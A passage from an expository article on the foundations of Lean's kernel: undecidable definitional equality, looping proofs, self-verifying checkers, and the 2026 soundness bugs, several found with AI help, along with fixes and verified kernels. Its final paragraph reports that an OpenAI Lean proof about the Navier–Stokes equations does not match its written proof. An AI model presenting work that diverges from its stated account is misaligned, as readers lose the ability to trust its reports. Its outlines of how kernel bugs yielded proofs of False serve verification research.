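and every one of these equalities is definitional. If M never stops, the chain continues forever without reaching 0. So *f*(0, *h*) is definitionally equal to 0 exactly when M halts. In that case *rfl* is a valid proof of the statement *f*(0, *h*) = 0, and otherwise it isn't. A program that could always decide whether a Lean proof is valid would therefore solve the halting problem.

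The slides reverse the condition, making *f*(0, *h*) equal to 0 when M never halts, which the definition of *f* rules out. An earlier, simpler version in *unique typing* (Carneiro 2018) has the correct direction. It uses a proposition T whose proofs can only be built from other proofs of T, so no first proof can be constructed. Assuming a proof of T anyway gives every function *F* a value *v* that is definitionally equal to *F*(*v*), which is enough to run any program without limit.

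Kevin Buzzard objected in that thread that nothing of type T exists, and that a false assumption causes worse trouble than undecidability. Carneiro replied that a false assumption lets one prove 0 = 1 as a theorem, but doesn't make 0 and 1 definitionally equal, so it is still meaningful to ask what *f*(0, *h*) computes to. Two days later, in the *lean's type theory* thread, he noticed that the false assumption isn't necessary. If it is undecidable whether A and B are equal under an assumption *x*, it is also undecidable whether the function sending *x* to A equals the function sending *x* to B, and comparing those functions requires no assumption.

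The argument isn't complete in every detail. Carneiro told Vergo that his paper "kind of handwaves" the step that embeds a Turing machine in definitional equality. The non-halting case also requires a "very hard theorem", that definitional equality doesn't collapse. If the assumption *h* made all numbers definitionally equal, *f*(0, *h*) would equal 0 whether or not M halted. Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* lists closely related statements, such as that two different universes are never definitionally equal, as conjectures he still believes. The undecidability result probably won't be fully rigorous until something similar is proved.

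### What the kernel does instead

The kernel doesn't try to follow Lean's ideal rules completely. When *f* receives the bare assumption *h*, the kernel sees no explicit accessibility proof and stops there. It will accept each of these equalities separately, where *k* is the reassembled version of *h* and M runs for at least one step:

> *f*(0, *h*) = *f*(0, *k*), because *h* and *k* prove the same statement
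>
> *f*(0, *k*) = *f*(1, *h*′), because the recursion can now advance

But if a proof requires *f*(0, *h*) = *f*(1, *h*′) directly, the kernel rejects the proof, because nothing leads it to try *k* as an intermediate term. The equality it checks is therefore not transitive, as Lean's reference documents. Ebner found another example that involves no accessibility proofs. In it, Lean accepted each of two functions as equal to the function that always returns 42, but not as equal to each other.

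Although non-transitivity makes the kernel reject some valid proofs, it doesn't make the kernel accept invalid ones. In the *lean's type theory* thread, Carneiro argued that every equality the kernel accepts also holds under the ideal rules, because the kernel's rules are a subset of them. His set-theoretic model covers the ideal rules, so it also covers whatever the kernel accepts. Ebner pointed out that the argument also needed a proof that computing an expression preserves its type, because the ideal rules require every expression involved to be well typed. He then found the necessary lemma in Carneiro's draft. The argument assumes that the kernel implements its rules correctly, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the code.

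Users can usually repair a rejected proof by stating the missing intermediate expression. In his slides, Carneiro suggests inserting an identity function, which returns its input unchanged but gives the kernel an intermediate type to check. When a newcomer asked about undecidability in the thread *The axiomatic details of Lean* (Kupiainen, 2019), Floris van Doorn, a Mathlib contributor, replied that the problem was "incredibly rare" and that he had never encountered it.

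Chris Hughes, another contributor, thought it happened "quite a lot" with recursion on accessibility proofs, and Carneiro agreed that it mainly showed up there. A function defined this way should satisfy its defining equations definitionally, but the user often gets only propositional equalities. When that happens, *rfl* fails and the user has to cite the equation as a theorem, as a Metamath author would have done anyway. Hughes's answer is compatible with van Doorn's, because van Doorn was talking about valid proofs that need special help, while Hughes was talking about a familiar inconvenience that is easy to work around.

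### Computations that never end

The halting construction doesn't make the kernel run forever, because the kernel gets stuck on *h*. In 2018, Carneiro still expected to prove strong normalization, the property that every computation in Lean's theory ends, whatever the order of its steps. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand published a counterexample in 2020.

Carneiro's version for Lean starts with the proposition "every proposition implies itself", which he calls True′. It makes a claim about all propositions, including True′, and Lean allows this. Let Q be the proposition "True′ implies True′", and let id be its obvious proof, the identity function. The construction needs two more functions:

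- *w* is a roundabout proof of Q. It takes a proof *z* of True′ and returns *z*(Q, id)(*z*).
- *om* is a roundabout proof of True′. Given a proposition A and a proof of A, it returns a different proof of A. Since A and Q are both true, Lean's axioms make them equal, so *om* takes *w* and converts it from a proof of Q into a proof of A.

When A is Q itself, the conversion has nothing to do and the kernel removes it, so *om*(Q, id) simplifies to *w*. Applying this to *om* gives a loop:

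> *om*(Q, id)(*om*) → *w*(*om*) → *om*(Q, id)(*om*) → …

The looping expression is a proof of True′, which is true, so no contradiction follows. It also contains no false assumption. Carneiro extends the loop to numbers by building an expression that should return 1 but first has to evaluate a looping proof. When the kernel checks whether this expression equals 1, it never finishes.

*Lean4Lean* therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls. This count includes calls such as unfolding a definition, but not those that only move to a smaller part of the same expression. The limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib. The official kernel also has timeouts and depth limits, though not in every part of its code. A proof that hits such a limit fails, so someone could use a looping proof to waste a checker's time but not to get a false theorem accepted.

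### Rocq and the limits of completeness

Carneiro told Vergo that type checking in Lean is undecidable "for the 'wrong' reasons", since very similar systems such as Rocq have decidable type checking. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is an older proof assistant that also uses dependent type theory. Carneiro's construction needs propositions that allow recursion on accessibility proofs and also have proof irrelevance, meaning that all proofs of a statement are definitionally equal. Rocq's ordinary propositions allow this recursion but lack proof irrelevance, while a separate kind of proposition has proof irrelevance but doesn't allow the recursion.

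The best evidence that dependent types can have a complete checker comes from MetaRocq, a project that verifies a type checker for Rocq inside Rocq. Its developers proved that the checker accepts only well-typed terms (correctness) and accepts all of them (completeness). Carneiro notes that the verified checker can't yet handle Rocq's standard library, because it lacks Rocq's rule equating *f* with the function sending *x* to *f*(*x*) and its mechanism for using one definition in several universes.

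The MetaRocq proof also assumes that computation in the theory always ends. By Gödel's second theorem, Rocq can't be expected to prove this about itself, because such a proof would imply Rocq's consistency. Even so, the theory that MetaRocq covers has dependent types, universes and inductive types, so none of these is enough to make type checking undecidable. Carneiro took the opposite approach with Lean4Lean. He first wrote a checker that handles all of Mathlib and then began proving things about it, but he can't prove it complete because Lean's rules are undecidable.

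In 2018, Carneiro attributed the undecidability of definitional equality to recursion from propositions into data, as with accessibility, and said that definitional equality would be decidable without it. But removing this recursion wouldn't guarantee that computations end, because the later Abel–Coquand example needs only conversions between equal propositions. The Lean4Lean project may lead to better typing rules, but Carneiro writes that changing the rules would come "at a high cost to existing users", and he currently recommends no changes.

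## Errors in checkers and the attempt to verify them

Even with a consistent foundation, a bug in the checker can make its results wrong. In the Maryland talk, Carneiro questioned the common belief that computers make fewer errors than people. He said that a correct program on modern error-correcting hardware can perform trillions of computations without an error, but a program with a bug can be wrong every time. He assumed that the number of bugs grows in proportion to a program's length, so a checker should be as simple as possible.

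He didn't think this was enough, because even a short program is more likely to contain a bug than the hardware is to fail. The next step is to prove the program correct. Correctness is a mathematical property, since one can describe both the program and its task without physics. But the proofs are long and tricky, and people make mistakes when they write them on paper, so he concluded that they are well suited to a proof assistant.

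### Metamath Zero

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero as a checker that could verify itself. In 2021 its verifier was about 2,000 lines of C. A separate proof assistant produces the proofs, and nobody has to trust it. The project also includes a programming language whose compiler is meant to output x86 machine code together with a proof that the code is correct. Carneiro planned to rewrite the verifier in this language and obtain a theorem of roughly this form:

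> if running the verifier's machine code gives the answer that φ follows from the axioms T, then φ does follow from T

Users would then only have to read a text file containing the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The proof goes in a separate binary file. Carneiro's example states Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The whole text file, which starts from the rules of propositional logic, fits on four slides.

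Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns proofs of consistency, and Carneiro's theorem doesn't imply that T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, every φ would follow from it, and Carneiro's theorem would be trivially true. His theorem is only about whether the program follows the rules, and he planned to prove it in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

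Some circularity remains because the verifier would check the proof of its own correctness, and a faulty verifier might accept a faulty proof. Carneiro's remedy is either to keep the verifier small enough for people to inspect or to run several independent checks of the same proof. One must also trust Peano arithmetic and the mathematical description of the processor.

Carneiro wanted to translate proofs from Lean and other systems into Metamath Zero, so that mathematicians could keep writing in Lean while a verified program checked the result. A translator would have to write out the equality steps that Lean's kernel now finds automatically, which would make the proofs longer.

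In April 2021 Carneiro described large parts of the project as complete, but the compiler was still in progress and the rewritten verifier was only a plan. *Lean4Lean* later listed Metamath Zero among the systems with self-verification, but the paper it cites is from 2020, before the talk, so the citation isn't evidence that he finished the last step. The goal is still realistic, because Myreen (2019), in *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*, presented such a proof for Milawa, a theorem prover whose kernel is also about 2,000 lines long. The proof covers the Lisp system that runs the kernel, down to some 7,000 machine instructions.

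### Lean4Lean

In his slides, Carneiro also asked whether Lean could be used to prove Lean correct, and answered, "Nope, way too complicated". He later attempted a version of this with Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, which lets him state and prove theorems about the checker in Lean itself. Its goal is more modest than Metamath Zero's because the theorems cover the checker's source code but not Lean's compiler or the machine code it produces.

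*Lean4Lean* justifies the project by the history of *soundness bugs*, errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Nobody reported one in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers then added three features to the kernel for speed: arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types, and primitive projections, which extract a component from a structure. Some soundness bugs "crept in" during this work.

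The checker is fast enough for practical use. It took 58.79 minutes to check Mathlib and its dependencies, compared with 44.54 minutes for the official C++ kernel on the same computer. Carneiro attributes the difference mainly to Lean's compiler and the way it represents data.

The 2026 version of the paper reports that Carneiro has verified the main body of the type checker. If its equality test succeeds, the two expressions are definitionally equal. When it simplifies an expression, the result is definitionally equal to the original, and when it infers a type for an expression, the expression has that type. But these theorems apply to a fixed library of definitions. He hasn't verified the code that adds a new definition or theorem to the library, and no one can use the kernel without that code. The code for inductive types and projections is also unverified, and the proofs still depend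 on some conjectures about Lean's type theory.

The most important of these is *unique typing*, which says that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. This matters for chaining equalities, because if *a* equals *b* as terms of type A, and *b* equals *c* as terms of type B, one can conclude that *a* equals *c* only if A and B are definitionally equal.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis claimed to prove unique typing, but he later found an error. In Lean's rules, typing depends on definitional equality, which depends on typing in turn. The thesis tried to break this circle by sorting typing derivations into numbered levels. The proof needed the following to hold when one substitutes an expression from level *j* into an expression from level *i*:

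> needed: the result is at level max(*i*, *j*)
>
> true: the result is at level *i* + *j*

The induction fails because levels can rise with each substitution. Carneiro still believes the conjecture. The consistency result still holds, because other ways of building the set-theoretic model don't need unique typing. The thesis describes Lean 3's theory, and its soundness proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4 because of nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures. A thesis by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of these changes.

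The verification has already uncovered a soundness bug. Lean stores a short summary with every expression, including a 20-bit number that records which variables are still unbound. If the number is 0, meaning that there are none, the kernel can skip some work. Carneiro had to prove that the summary is always right, but he could not do so for expressions nested so deeply that the number no longer fits in 20 bits. The code tested for this overflow, but after printing an error message it continued with the value 0. He worked out that a similar overflow in universe expressions would let someone prove two different universes equal.

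Lean's developers changed the code so that the program crashes instead. This prevents the false proof, but the verification still relies on an assumption that is, strictly speaking, false, because Lean's logic doesn't account for the crash. Carneiro described the bug as "found entirely theoretically". Ordinary tests would probably have missed it, since nobody writes expressions that large.

### The Lean bugs of July and August 2026

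In summer 2026 people began using AI systems to search Lean's kernel for bugs and found many. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, dated July 22, describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check that *opaque* definitions, which it never unfolds, contain no free variables. A free variable can stand for an unproved assumption, so a finished definition must not contain any. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

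The next bug attracted more attention. The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False three days later.

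The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. In these, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For this example, the kernel generates an auxiliary type for lists of trees. If the outer type has a parameter that its elements never use, the parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter, so it could accept an ill-typed expression.

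Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that the kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections that let the expression through. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager, adds that Kumar used the bug knowingly to publicize a company whose product uses Candle, a verified checker that Kumar co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see that it was a cheat. One party to the wager expects that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI review.

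Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, dated August 21, list several more errors. One was in the cache of expressions already found equal, which the kernel checks first in the comparison procedure described earlier. This was a soundness bug, which an OpenAI agent used to produce two different proofs of False. The cache combined results transitively, although the kernel's equality test is not transitive. The kernel could therefore reject *a* = *c* at first, but accept it after comparing *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*.

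Carneiro had argued in 2018 that non-transitivity was harmless because every equality the kernel accepts also holds under the ideal rules. That argument still holds, because the chained equalities hold under those rules too. The problem arose when the kernel generated the recursion rule for an inductive type. A crafted definition exploited the equality test's changing answers to produce a rule whose type didn't match its computation. *Lean4Lean* describes the same kind of cache in Carneiro's checker. His theorem about the equality test would not have exposed the problem, since it requires only that every "yes" be true, but a proof about the generated recursion rules should have exposed it.

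The table shows which of these parts a checker for set theory would need, taking Metamath's as the model.

| Number | Release | What failed | Needed for set theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14484 | July 22 | check for free variables in opaque definitions | yes, if the checker handles definitions |
| #14576 | July 28 | nested inductive types | no |
| #14806 | August 21 | cache of definitional equalities | no |
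| #14807 | August 21 | test of whether an expression is a proposition | no |
| #14838 | August 21 | memory management in Lean's runtime | every program needs some form of it |

The fourth bug let someone extract data from a proof, which is dangerous in a system with proof irrelevance. Metamath avoids this bug because its formulas cannot refer to proofs. It avoids the first bug only by moving the problem to a separate tool. Its checkers treat definitions as additional axioms, and the tool has to confirm that they are harmless.

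The bugs also fit Carneiro's account of how Lean 4's kernel grew, since all three features he listed caused trouble that summer. The Collatz proof relied on nested types, the fourth bug involved projections, and Lean had to require a newer version of its large-number library because older ones could produce wrong results.

### Paulson's and de Moura's replies

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed the design of Lean's kernel, which has inductive types built in. Set theory and simple type theory instead start from a few principles, from which users construct inductive types. In set theory, for example, users can define the natural numbers as the smallest set containing zero and closed under successor, then prove that recursion on it works. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step.

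This explains the Collatz bug well, but simple type theory is on Paulson's side, so the contrast isn't strictly between sets and types. Lean 3 also kept nested types out of the kernel by translating them into simpler inductive types, and *Lean4Lean* reports that Lean 4's developers moved them into the kernel for performance. Removing inductive types altogether would be harder, because many equations that the kernel now checks by computation could become theorems that users have to cite.

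Paulson also doubted the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He added that only systems with stored proofs seem to need everything in the kernel. But storing complete proofs doesn't require a large kernel, since Metamath does so and its checkers are tiny.

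In reply to the wider criticism, de Moura said that the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and that the error was in the code rather than in Lean's theory. He still thought independent kernels worked, because the false proof had needed two separate bugs, but users had to keep both programs up to date. He rejected proposals to restrict the programs that construct Lean proofs, because the kernel itself has to reject bad input, whatever produced it. Even so, he said of such cases, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

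Independent checkers had a mixed record on the August bugs. Nanoda rejected both false proofs that used the equality cache, and the false proofs based on an earlier batch of bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with AI. This is better than Paulson's remark suggests, though people found these bugs by searching the kernel, not because nanoda had rejected a published theorem. But nanoda accepted the false proof based on #14807, while Lean's developers believed that Lean4Lean was free of that bug.

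Lean4Lean shared the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the C++ kernel. He copied the kernel's structure deliberately, so that a proof about Lean4Lean would also be evidence that the official code was correct. But until the proof is complete, the two programs are likely to have the same bugs. De Moura thought that finishing the verification of inductive types would have revealed the Collatz bug.

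### Verified kernels for Lean

By October there was a finished proof of this kind for a different checker, con-leche, which is a Lean kernel written in Lean. De Moura (2026) announced con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the consistency proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every library con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, built along the lines of Carneiro's. It assumes that the set theory is consistent, so it doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. Con-leche is also fast, checking Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

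This supersedes the 2021 assessment of "way too complicated", but the circularity that Carneiro described then remains. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. The second dependence matters because a proof about source code doesn't cover faults like the memory bug in the table. Carneiro's plan for Metamath Zero would cover them by proving the machine code correct. Breitner instead used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both compilers or both runtimes, so checking a theorem with both programs gives good protection.

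Errors outside the kernel can mislead readers too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in a function that cuts up text could put Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. Lean 4.35 added a command that exports a project and rechecks it in isolation, optionally with all the additional kernels.

Many AI-written proofs now come with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October include it. But no checker can show that a formal statement means what its author intended. The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying text.
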